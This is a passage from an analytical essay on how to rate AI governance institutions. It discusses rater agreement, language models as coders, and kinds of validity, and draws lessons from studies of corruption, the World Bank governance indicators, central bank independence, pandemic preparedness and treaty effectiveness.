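On this evidence, a large drift in raters' standards across every country looks unlikely. A small drift would be hard to rule out, and it would matter because the disputed average decline is also small. Experts on AI governance could be more prone to such drift because they have few years of past scores to compare with, and one alarming incident could make them all stricter towards every regulator at once.

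### Agreement in a rating of AI developers

Few ratings in AI governance report how well their raters agree. Mushkani (2025) undertakes to do so for the AI Pluralism Index in *Measuring What Matters*. The index is designed to measure how far the people affected by AI can shape it, and rates developers, mostly companies, on participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability.

Mushkani's index leaves raters relatively little room for opinion. They give credit only for public evidence, such as an audit report or the minutes of an advisory body, and score most practices 0, 0.5 or 1. They are most likely to disagree over the middle score, which is for partial evidence. The plan is for two people to independently code a sample for each release, and for the index to report their agreement. The pilot account gives the developers' scores but no agreement statistic (kappa or alpha), so readers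 can't yet tell how often two coders would reach the same score.

Missing evidence may be a bigger problem than disagreement. OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 and Anthropic 0.20, but raters found evidence on only about 40 percent of the indicators for OpenAI and 28 percent for Anthropic. These scores average only the indicators with evidence. Mushkani's method also produces a lower bound, which treats every unknown practice as absent, and an upper bound, which treats it as present. If coverage is the same across the four areas, the bounds are

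- OpenAI: 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.13 to 0.13 + 0.60 = 0.73
- Anthropic: 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.06 to 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.78

The order of the two companies would still be uncertain even if two coders agreed on every document they read. Mushkani recommends that buyers rely on the lower bound, which rewards companies for publishing evidence.

### Language models as raters

Language models can rate far more cheaply than experts. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García had two models answer 53 of V-Dem's questions about 171 countries for less than €150. They estimate that human coders would cost tens of thousands of euros.

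Both models' scores broadly agreed with the experts' for easy countries. Where the experts disagreed among themselves, the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o scored about 80 percent of countries lower than the experts did, and Llama-3.1 scored 97 percent of them higher. Averaging the two models' scores cancelled much of the difference, but it would not have done so if both models had scored countries lower than the experts did.

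Developers have since replaced both models, and newer ones may lean differently or less. Users would have to check each new model against people, because nobody knows its leaning in advance. Averaging a hundred runs of the same model wouldn't remove its leaning, because r in the formula for averaging raters would be close to 1.

Models seem to do better at reading documents than at judging countries from general knowledge. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, used a model to find passages in company documents that acknowledge a risk. The model agreed with human coders (kappa 0.64 to 0.88) more than the human coders agreed with one another (0.43 to 0.72), though the ranges overlap. A person reviewed the model's findings, the quoted evidence and the original documents before deciding whether a company had acknowledged each risk.

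The largest application to governance documents is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, in which a model has classified more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, mostly American, by which of 24 types of risk they address. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which builds on the map, explains that each document gets a score from 1 to 3 for each type of risk, and that good coverage requires clear and specific references over several sentences. The scores therefore measure how much a document discusses a risk, so a long statement of concern could score as well as an enforceable rule.

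According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, the Georgetown research centre that worked on the map, the pilot compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The team then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says it has evaluated the method for reliability and that a systematic validation study is still under way.

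The pilot listed "governance failure" among the risks that documents covered most, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative now warns that the model does not understand the category well enough for anyone to rely on that finding. Another of the Initiative's pages still lists it among the most covered. Six careless human coders would make different mistakes, but a model that misunderstands a category can misapply it in the same way a thousand times, producing scores that are consistent but wrong.

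The MIT team also found that the model tends to record coverage wherever a document uses governance language. Even a mild tendency of this kind can badly distort a count. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 documents address a rare risk, and the model finds all of them but also wrongly credits 48 of the other 950. It classifies about 95 percent of the documents correctly, and its kappa with a perfect human coder is about 0.65, which counts as "substantial" agreement. But it reports 98 documents, nearly twice the true number.

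Language models may be more useful for collecting evidence than for scoring it. V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their scores. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that models supply background information with references, which the experts then verify. For the UK AI Security Institute, a model could gather every published evaluation and the developers' responses. Five experts could then check this evidence and rate the institute. They would first rate the same imaginary institutes so that their scales could be compared.

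## Do governance ratings agree with measured results?

Good methods can make experts' ratings consistent, but consistent ratings can still be wrong. Checking them requires evidence that doesn't come from other raters. Few people have tried this for AI governance. In other fields, researchers have compared governance ratings with the gravel in village roads, inflation and pandemic deaths, with mixed results.

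### Kinds of validity

A rating has content validity if its questions cover the concept it claims to measure. An index of regulators' strength that left out legal powers would lack content validity. A rating has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of something different. If an institute's scores for independence rose and fell exactly with its budget, the scores would probably be measuring its size.

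A rating has criterion validity when it agrees with an independent record of what it is meant to measure, such as inspection results or a count of accidents. If the recorded events come after the rating, researchers call this predictive validity. This is a harder test, because raters who already know the outcome may let it affect their scores.

Most checks on governance indices are convergent, meaning they compare one index with another, since other indices are easy to find. But agreement between two indices is good evidence of their accuracy only if their errors differ. Suppose a share *t* of the variation in each index comes from the truth, a share *s* comes from errors common to both, and the rest comes from errors specific to each. Then the correlation between the two indices is *t* + *s*, and the correlation of each with the truth is √*t*.

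| Share from the truth (*t*) | Share from common errors (*s*) | Correlation between the indices | Correlation of each with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the correlation of 0.80 couldn't tell an excellent pair of indices from a worthless one.

AI indices may well share errors, since several use the same data on courts and democracy. Their lists of sources understate the overlap, because V-Dem is also one of the 35 sources for the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). If V-Dem's experts misjudge a country, their mistake can therefore reach the Global Index on Responsible AI twice, directly and through the World Bank's indicators.

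### A text-based index of AI governance

Zhang and Khanam (2026), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, built a six-dimension index from the text of 72 policy documents that eight leading AI jurisdictions published between 2016 and 2025. They report that the index passed all their checks of validity over time and agrees with established benchmarks.

Checks over time usually test whether scores change when the known history of policy suggests they should. A score for regulation should rise, for example, after a jurisdiction adopts a binding law. Passing these checks is a good sign that the index reflects the documents correctly. Agreement with benchmarks is convergent evidence, but it is weaker than it looks if the benchmarks also rely on published laws and strategies, as many country indices do. Two such measures would agree to some extent even if nobody obeyed the laws.

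Zhang and Khanam also compared their index with private investment in AI. They found that combining real regulation with policy that presents AI as an opportunity was consistently sufficient for high investment, but no single dimension was necessary or sufficient.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. All eight jurisdictions are leaders in AI, so the sample leaves out any country with the same policies but little investment, which could refute the claim. The investment may also have led to the policies, because governments have more reason to write both kinds of policy where investors are already putting money into AI. Most AI governance institutions exist to reduce harm, which investment doesn't measure. None of these checks tested whether companies complied with the policies or whether anyone was safer.

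*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) relies even more on agreement between methods. It scores how AI policy documents divide their attention among competing priorities, and it treats agreement among keyword counts, topic models, measures of similarity in meaning and language models as "cumulative validation". The patterns also appeared in larger collections that others had assembled. This is a fair test of whether the instrument describes documents consistently, but because all these methods analyse policy text, they can establish what a proposal emphasises, not whether it worked.

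### Corruption in Indonesian road projects

*Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken 2009) compares opinions of governance with physical evidence. It studies 477 villages in Java that were building short roads of rock, sand and gravel with government money, typically about $8,800 each. Officials could steal by overstating the price or quantity of the materials they bought.

After the villages finished the roads, engineers dug ten holes in each one, 40 centimetres square, and measured the materials inside. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers in neighbouring villages and asked workers what they had earned. Olken also built four test roads to find out how much material is normally lost during construction. He compared his estimate of each road's true cost with what the village had reported. On average, about 24 percent of the money was missing.

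Olken's team also asked 3,691 villagers how likely corruption was in the project, with five answers from "none" to "very high". About 36 percent answered above "none" or declined to answer. Olken counted both as suspicion because many people seemed uncomfortable saying that there was corruption.

The villagers' beliefs contained only a little information. When the missing amount was 10 percent larger, the share of villagers who suspected corruption was only about 0.3 percentage points higher. At that rate, the share would be 39 percent in a village with twice the average amount missing, up from 36 percent. Errors in the engineers' figures don't seem to explain why the link was so weak. Olken split the holes and price quotations in half and used one half to correct for noise in the other, and the estimated link grew only slightly.

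Villagers were more likely to suspect theft when officials inflated prices, since most people know what a load of sand costs. They barely responded to inflated quantities, which even engineers can't judge without careful measurement. On average, officials hid essentially all of the missing money by inflating quantities, perhaps because their neighbours couldn't detect it.

Experts who rate AI governance institutions can see that a safety institute has published an evaluation or signed an access agreement. They usually can't see whether the developer fixed any weaknesses the evaluation found, or whether it gave the testers its most capable model. Their ratings probably reflect an institute's public work more than what developers do in private, where a developer would evade scrutiny if it wanted to.

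Villagers' beliefs were also biased in ways that surveying more people would not have fixed. Within the same village, where everyone was judging the same road, men and better-educated people reported more corruption. A given percentage increase in schooling changed the answers two to three times as much as the same percentage increase in missing money. More ethnically diverse villages reported more corruption, but the engineers found less missing money there. Olken suggests that people who trust their neighbours less attend more meetings to check on the project, which makes stealing harder. Survey evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

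A more serious problem for evaluating institutions is that villagers' opinions largely failed to reflect a reform that worked. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in these villages in which raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent reduced the missing money by eight percentage points. The audits had a much smaller effect on survey answers, in most versions of the analysis too small to distinguish from chance. When villagers received invitations to oversight meetings along with anonymous comment forms, the missing money hardly changed, but they reported more corruption. The survey alone would have suggested that audits did little and that involving the public made corruption worse.

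Experts might likewise fail to notice if a new regulator made AI developers more careful. They might think developers had become worse if the regulator published more of the failures it found.

Surveys could improve their ratings of AI institutions at little cost by asking every expert to rate the same well-known regulator and adjusting for the answers. Olken made a similar adjustment using villagers' ratings of the president of Indonesia. Without it, the link between their beliefs about corruption and missing money was not statistically significant. Everyone was judging the same president, so differences in those ratings mostly reflected how people used the scale. The adjustment resembles V-Dem's vignettes, but it also captures people's reluctance to accuse a real person.

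### The dispute over the Worldwide Governance Indicators

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, first published in 1999, combine surveys and expert ratings into scores for more than 200 economies on six dimensions, including the rule of law and government effectiveness. Their creators have spent years defending them against two main criticisms.

The political scientist Marcus Kurtz and the sociologist Andrew Schrank argued that the indicators reflect a halo effect, in which people think well of a government when the economy grows quickly, whatever the government has done. They found that countries with faster growth over the previous two years got higher scores for government effectiveness, after allowing for income, education and population.

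Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, who created the indicators, repeated the analysis for all six dimensions and seven different years in *Growth and Governance* (2006). In 32 of the 42 cases, recent growth went with significantly higher scores, as Kurtz and Schrank would expect. They then switched to the logarithm of income, which fits the data better, and to a measure of education available for about 150 countries instead of 100. After these changes, recent growth went with significantly higher scores in only six cases and with significantly lower scores in seven.

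They also argued that the original link could be explained without bias. If good government produces growth over decades, well-governed countries will tend to have grown recently too. When they added growth over the previous 20 years to the analysis, recent growth was statistically significant in only one of five periods. Long-run growth was also linked to a measure of civil service professionalism that Kurtz and Schrank had praised as free of such bias.

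Their last defence was that any halo would be small, accounting for between 1.6 and 5.6 percent of the variation in scores between countries. But at 5.6 percent, a country whose growth is one standard deviation above average would gain √0.056, or about 0.24 standard deviations, on its score, which could move it several places in the crowded middle of a ranking.

The reply makes a large halo effect unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. AI governance ratings need the same test, perhaps with recent AI investment in place of economic growth. Experts may rate the governance of countries with thriving AI companies too highly or too harshly.

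Kaufmann and colleagues also defended the indicators on grounds of convergent validity. Surveys of firms agreed fairly well with other sources, and their correlation with the answers of ordinary people in 23 African countries was 0.7. Kaufmann and colleagues argued that the two should have disagreed if business people had a peculiar view of good government. Kurtz and Schrank replied in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions* that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because measures can agree without measuring governance. They added that the indicators already include most rival measures of the rule of law, which leaves few outside measures to check them against.

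The agreement between firms and households seems to me stronger evidence than Kurtz and Schrank allow, because the two groups have different interests. But both are in the same economy, so both could be responding to its prosperity.

Kurtz and Schrank also objected that the definitions had shifted. Italy's score for the rule of law fell from 0.97 in 1996 to 0.37 in 2006, below Tunisia's and Jordan's. Over those years, the makers changed their definition of the rule of law from one based on respect for the rules that govern dealings between citizens and the state to one centred on contracts, police, courts and crime. Readers can't tell how much of the fall came from changes in Italy and how much from the new definition. China's rise in the Oxford Insights index has the same problem.

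Thomas (2009), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, asked whether the indicators have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure. She warned that policymakers might be relying on "wrong data, rather than poor data".

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009) replied in *Response to “What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?”* that scholars have no agreed definition of governance, so a critic who prefers another one should build an index and show that it gives different results. They also rejected convergent validity as a test, using a joke theory that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt. Their corruption indicator fails the test because its correlation with alphabetical order is only −0.06. The alphabetical order of countries' three-letter codes has a correlation of 0.85, so by this test it would be the better measure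 of corruption.

Their serious point is that people who choose a measure because it fits a theory can't then use it to test that theory. For example, someone who picked the AI governance index that best matched private investment couldn't then use it to show that good governance attracts investment. But this argument does little to answer Thomas's question, and it doesn't apply to a comparison like Olken's, because his engineers measured gravel without needing any theory of what causes corruption.

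The World Bank has since changed the indicators a good deal. A new team took over in 2025 and published a revised method that December. Jiang and colleagues recalculated every score back to 1996 and now let the global average change over time. A scale from 0 to 100 with fixed benchmarks has replaced the old percentile ranks, according to the World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026). Jiang and colleagues exclude sources that merely compile other governance indicators, such as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, but concede that the judgements in the remaining expert sources may overlap.

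A single question can now count towards two of the six dimensions, which automatically makes the dimensions' scores more alike and discriminant validity harder to establish. Jiang and colleagues refuse to combine the six dimensions into a single score, partly because of such overlaps. They also warn that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions, and that the indicators aren't detailed enough to link a change in a score to a particular policy.

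*Measuring governance*, a later critique, argues that composite indicators of this kind mix the causes, characteristics and consequences of governance. The Global Index agrees with measures of the rule of law partly because it includes such measures, and a rating of AI institutions that included the number of incidents would agree with that number partly for the same reason.

### Central bank laws and inflation

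Economists who study central banks have a large advantage because governments have published inflation figures for decades. Many economists believe that a central bank keeps inflation lower if politicians can't interfere with it. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) tested this with data on up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989.

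"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" scored 16 features of each central bank's legal charter from 0 to 1. For instance, a governor's term of more than eight years earned 1, and a governor whom the government could dismiss unconditionally earned 0. The scores deliberately left out how officials applied the law, which the paper measured separately by counting how often each bank changed its governor.

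To keep a few cases of extreme inflation from dominating the results, they converted each inflation rate π into

D = π ÷ (1 + π)

so that inflation of 100 percent becomes 0.5. The table gives the estimated change in D when legal independence goes from 0 to 1, or when a bank has one more change of governor per year.

| | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | −0.06 (significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
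| Changes of governor per year | −0.08 (marginal) | 0.28 (significant) |
| Observations (one country in one decade) | 79 | 135 |

In industrial countries, central banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no measurable difference, but frequent changes of governor were associated with much higher inflation. If a developing country with 11 percent inflation replaced its governor every two years instead of every five, the estimate implies that inflation would be about 23 percent. The calculation uses D, which is inflation divided by one plus inflation. The country would have 0.3 more changes of governor per year, so D would rise from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.184.

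A central bank's legal independence was sometimes a poor guide to inflation. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had some of the highest inflation in the sample even though their central banks had above-average legal independence. Japan's central bank had little legal independence, but inflation was low because the finance ministry strongly opposed it.

Even in industrial countries, the result came from limits on central bank lending to the government. Such lending is a direct route to inflation. Rules about the governor, the bank's objectives and who sets policy added nothing significant. An index that averages many legal powers can therefore predict an outcome because of only a few of them, and its makers may not know which. In a rating of AI regulators, the power to stop a model's release might matter while a duty to consult does not.

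Cukierman and colleagues also asked specialists in 23 countries how independent their central bank was in practice. In the 1980s data, their answers predicted inflation well, but the legal index did not. Expert opinion seems to have carried information that the statutes lacked. But the specialists presumably knew their country's inflation rate when they answered, and may have assumed that high inflation meant the bank wasn't very independent.

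Reverse causation also affects governor turnover as a measure, because a government may sack a governor for failing to control inflation. Cukierman and colleagues tested which came first and concluded that turnover and inflation contribute to each other. Frequent changes of governor in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and high inflation predicted more changes of governor.

Later studies disagree about how solid these results are. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001), which used new data on governors and included the 1990s, found that the link between inflation and governor turnover often disappeared after allowing for other influences. Where the link remained, it depended on a group of countries with high inflation. *Dynamic Central Bank Independence Indices and Inflation Rate* (2022) followed changes in independence over time and allowed for the possibility that inflation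 prompts reform. Its preliminary results support the view that independence lowers inflation in both developing and rich countries. Economists still disagree about the size of the effect, even though they have studied dozens of countries for three decades and agree on the outcome to measure. AI governance has no agreed outcome and a much shorter history of research.

On this evidence, formal powers are most informative in countries where officials generally follow the law, and when the power directly affects the outcome. A rating of AI institutions could also include simple facts about practice that, like a count of governors, are hard to disguise. For example, it could record how long an institute's directors stay in post, how often ministers rewrite its remit, and how many days it had access to the newest models.

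The legal index, the turnover of governors and the specialists' answers also agreed poorly with one another, although all three were meant to measure independence. A researcher who required such measures to agree (convergent validity) might have discarded the ones that did predict inflation.

### Pandemic preparedness and deaths

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were for an epidemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit, using 140 questions. The United States ranked first. Within months, COVID-19 made it possible to compare the rankings with how countries fared in a real epidemic, a kind of test that is possible for few governance indices.

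The Global Health Security Index seemed to fail as a predictor of COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky et al., 2020) compared two ratings with deaths per million people in the first months of the pandemic. One was the index, and the other was the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment of countries' defences against health emergencies under the World Health Organization. The ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, and of 0.31 and 0.37 respectively with deaths. These positive correlations mean that countries rated as better prepared tended to have more recorded deaths. The share of a country's population aged 65 and over predicted deaths much better than either rating did.

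The ratings did little better at predicting how quickly a country found its first case. Among the 26 countries that had reported cases linked to China by 20 February 2020, the number of travellers likely to be carrying the virus explained most of the differences in timing.

*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* found that most published attempts to check the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) against the scale of the epidemic had judged it a failure. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* cites poor results across 195 countries and among the mostly rich members of the OECD.

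But countries with weak health systems also count deaths badly. Suppose a well-prepared country has 1,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people and records 90 percent of them, while a poorly prepared one has 1,500 and records 40 percent. The official figures will be 900 and 600, and the better-prepared country will appear to have done worse.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for this and then for age, holding countries' pre-pandemic income constant. The ratios below give the change in death rates, 300 days after a country's first case, for each 10 percent step on the index. A ratio above 1 means better-prepared countries had higher death rates.

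| Deaths counted | Ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

With both corrections, each step on the index was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths. At 100 days the association was stronger, with a ratio of 0.84 (interval 0.75 to 0.95).

The corrected result is better evidence than the early studies, because the index wasn't designed to predict how old a population is or how well it keeps records. It isn't decisive, though, because the interval at 300 days reaches 1.00, the value for no effect. Researchers also had to estimate the unrecorded deaths, and if they used data on health system quality to do so, some of the agreement would come from the estimates.

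The timing of the test mattered as much as the corrections. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with death rates in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55). The later figures probably reflect vaccination as well as the first response, although a good measure of preparedness arguably should predict both. With so few countries, the change might also be partly due to chance.

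Haider and colleagues recommended adding a measure of population health to the index. That would probably improve its predictions, but the index would then partly measure things a government can't change before an epidemic, such as the age of its population. Similarly, an AI governance index could predict incidents better if it included the number of AI systems in use, but it would be a less direct measure of governance. It seems better to rate institutions on governance alone and account for the amount of AI in use when comparing results.

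Researchers can partly avoid the problem of uncounted COVID-19 deaths by using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for 59 countries. Excess mortality works because many countries register nearly all deaths, whatever the cause. AI governance has no comparable record, so researchers would struggle to estimate how many AI incidents go unrecorded.

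Suppose country A has a weak regulator and records about 20 of its 100 serious AI incidents a year. Country B has only 70 incidents because its regulator is strong, but it records 42 of them because companies must report. A sound index that ranks B above A will seem wrong, because B has more than twice as many recorded incidents, while an index that ranks A first, perhaps because A has published more strategies, will seem right.

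## Can an institution's effect be separated from what would have happened anyway?

Even with a complete count of AI incidents, judging an institution's effectiveness would require an estimate of the counterfactual, the number of incidents there would have been without the institution. Researchers who study international regimes, the rules and organisations that governments set up to handle a shared problem, have spent decades working out how to estimate counterfactuals. They worked mainly on pollution treaties, where, as in AI governance, there are few cases and no one can observe what would have happened otherwise.

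### A score for regimes

The best-known result of that work is a formula called the Oslo-Potsdam solution, which Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), explain and defend:

effectiveness = (actual result − result without the regime) ÷ (best achievable result − result without the regime)

A regime that made no difference scores 0, and one that achieved everything possible scores 1.

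Suppose an institution exists to raise the share of frontier models that outsiders test before release. Suppose also that this share is 50 percent and the best achievable share is 90 percent. The institution's score then depends on how many models outsiders would have tested without it.

| Share tested without the institution | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | (50 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) | 0.50 |
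| 20 percent | (50 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) | 0.43 |
| 45 percent | (50 − 45) ÷ (90 − 45) | 0.11 |

Nothing observable differs between the rows. An analyst who thinks developers would have invited testers anyway, to protect their reputations, will choose the last row and conclude that the institution is nearly useless. The score also depends on the best achievable share. If some minor models aren't worth testing and the best share is 60 percent, the score in the middle row rises from 0.43 to 0.75.

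*Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Helm and Sprinz, 2000) applied the formula to two European agreements on air pollution. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. The 1988 Sofia Protocol required them to bring nitrogen oxides back to their 1987 level by the end of 1994.

Research teams in ten countries asked officials, environmental campaigners and academics how far their government would have cut sulphur emissions without the regime. Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers with those of one expert who had followed the regime for years. For nitrogen oxides, they had only that expert's answers. They defined the best result as the cuts that would minimise the total cost, across all countries, of pollution and of reducing it.

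| Cut in emissions | Without the regime | Actual | Best | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 41% | 49% | 62% | 0.39 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 11% | 14% | 21% | 0.31 |

(The scores differ slightly from what the rounded percentages would give.)

Both scores depend on the assumption that damage grows faster and faster as pollution exceeds what the land can absorb. When Helm and Sprinz kept the same emissions and expert answers but assumed that damage rises in proportion to pollution, the best cuts became deeper and the scores fell to 0.24 and 0.11.

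Small measurement errors can also change the score greatly when there is little room for improvement. For Italy's nitrogen oxides, the best result was about one percentage point better than the result without the regime. A one-point error in measuring Italy's actual emissions would change its score by 1.41, more than the full range of the scale. Helm and Sprinz publish this sensitivity for each country, and a rating of AI institutions would need the same figure wherever developers already do most of what anyone could ask of them.

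Helm and Sprinz scored emissions because countries measure them fairly reliably and scientists know they cause damage. It is much less certain that testing a model prevents harm. A score of 0.43 for the AI institution would therefore describe its influence on testing, and nobody could convert it into an estimate of harm prevented.

### The dispute with Oran Young

Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental regimes, objected to both of the numbers that nobody can observe. Helm and Sprinz had justified their estimate of the result without a regime by treating that result as a Nash equilibrium, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others do, and ignores the pollution it sends abroad. Young pointed out that a game can have several such equilibria. He also argued that the approach exaggerates what the regime adds, because it assumes no cooperation outside the regime,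 and that it leaves out changes in population, the economy and technology.

He called the best achievable result "an essentially contested concept", because people disagree about what they should be aiming for. The formula also ignores side effects. An institution that got 90 percent of models tested would score a perfect 1 in the example above, even if the tests delayed useful medical systems and did more harm than good.

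Hovi and colleagues conceded that there can be several equilibria and that their theory omits important factors. They rejected the charge of exaggeration as too general. In experiments where game theory predicts that selfish players will contribute nothing to a shared fund, people typically contribute 40 to 60 percent of their money in a single round. Hovi and colleagues suggested these players may care about more than money, in which case a Nash equilibrium can include a lot of cooperation. In any case, the experts who made the estimates knew how much countries had cooperated before the regime.

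Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal added that every theory in political science leaves things out, and that a critic should offer a better method. Young, in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), was not persuaded that a faulty measure is better than none. In their rejoinder, *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003), they called their measure imperfect but thought it too early to abandon.

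Their best argument is that an analyst who wants to know only whether a regime became more effective can tolerate a wrong estimate of what would have happened without it, provided the error stays about the same over time. Suppose 20 percent of models would have been tested without the institution, but the analyst estimates 30 percent. If the share actually tested rises from 50 to 60 percent, the true score rises from 0.43 to 0.57 and the analyst's from 0.33 to 0.50. Both of the analyst's scores are too low, but they correctly show an increase.

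This argument is weaker for AI, because what companies would do anyway can change quickly. If outside testing becomes normal practice, the true share without the institution might rise from 20 to 40 percent while the actual share rises from 50 to 60 percent. The true score would then fall from 0.43 to 0.40, but an analyst who kept the old estimate of 20 percent would report a rise to 0.57. Young warned against such static assumptions, and Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, also argues that the measure does not deal adequately with time.

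Hovi and colleagues suggest publishing the spread of the experts' estimates, which would take little effort. If experts estimate that anywhere from 10 to 45 percent of models would have been tested without the institution, evaluators should report its score as "between 0.11 and 0.50".

The dispute ended amicably. Young and Underdal later worked with Helmut Breitmeier to compare two databases of environmental regimes. In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2011), the three concluded that regimes clearly make a difference. It is much easier to agree that regimes matter in general than to agree on a score for any one of them.

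### Promises that are easy to keep

It is much easier to see whether countries comply with a treaty than to work out what they would have done without it. By the 1990s, a group of legal scholars and political scientists had argued that countries comply with most treaties even when nobody enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted this observation but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

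Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time but still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier pieces. A school board member who didn't notice the switch might conclude that rehearsals are a waste of money. For treaties, the equivalent of a piece's difficulty is what they call the depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it.

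Some famous treaties were shallow in this sense. The 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second agreement in the series let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Helsinki Protocol required cuts of 30 percent in sulphur emissions, but the experts Helm and Sprinz consulted thought Europe as a whole would have cut them by 41 percent without it.

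Downs and colleagues use a model of trade to show why shallow agreements need little enforcement. In the model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods can sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, and even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. In their view, trade and European integration fit this pattern, because member states strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments.

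Ambitious treaties may therefore have more violations. According to Downs and colleagues, the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced. The naval treaty would rank below the missile agreements on compliance, though this alone doesn't show that it achieved more.

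AI developers write many of their own commitments, so selection is probably a worse problem for these commitments than for treaties. If ten companies promise to let outsiders test their models, and eight were already doing so, then 100 percent compliance means that only two companies have changed what they do.

A shallow promise may still be worth having, because its depth can increase after companies sign it. If three of the eight companies would have stopped testing two years later because of competition, the promise now accounts for the behaviour of five. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating depth from practice at the time of signing or from the earlier trend, but both methods would miss those three. A rater would want at least a record of what each company did before it signed, and some evidence of whether rivals that did not sign have since cut back on testing.

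### What studies of treaties have found

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, published what it describes as the first systematic review of whether international treaties work. Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. His colleague Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

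Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable effect on average for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they included enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

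Before the review, the team published a protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, in which they planned the comparisons by policy area and enforcement. This makes it less likely that they found these patterns by trying comparisons until a pattern appeared.

The conclusion that most treaties don't work still goes further than the evidence. To combine studies of child labour with studies of trade, the team converted every result to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). A treaty that reduced a harm by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5, would have a z of 4, while one that reduced it by 10 percent, with a standard error of 10, would have a z of 1. Trade data are abundant and precise, so trade treaties would look better on this measure even if their effects were no larger. Poirier and Hoffman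 acknowledge that many treaties may not have been studied rigorously. Sprinz's encyclopedia entry *Effectiveness* cites later research in which legally binding agreements on European water quality did better than non-binding ones.

The finding on enforcement fits the theory of Downs and colleagues, but governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. Adding sanctions to a treaty that governments did not care about might have much less effect.

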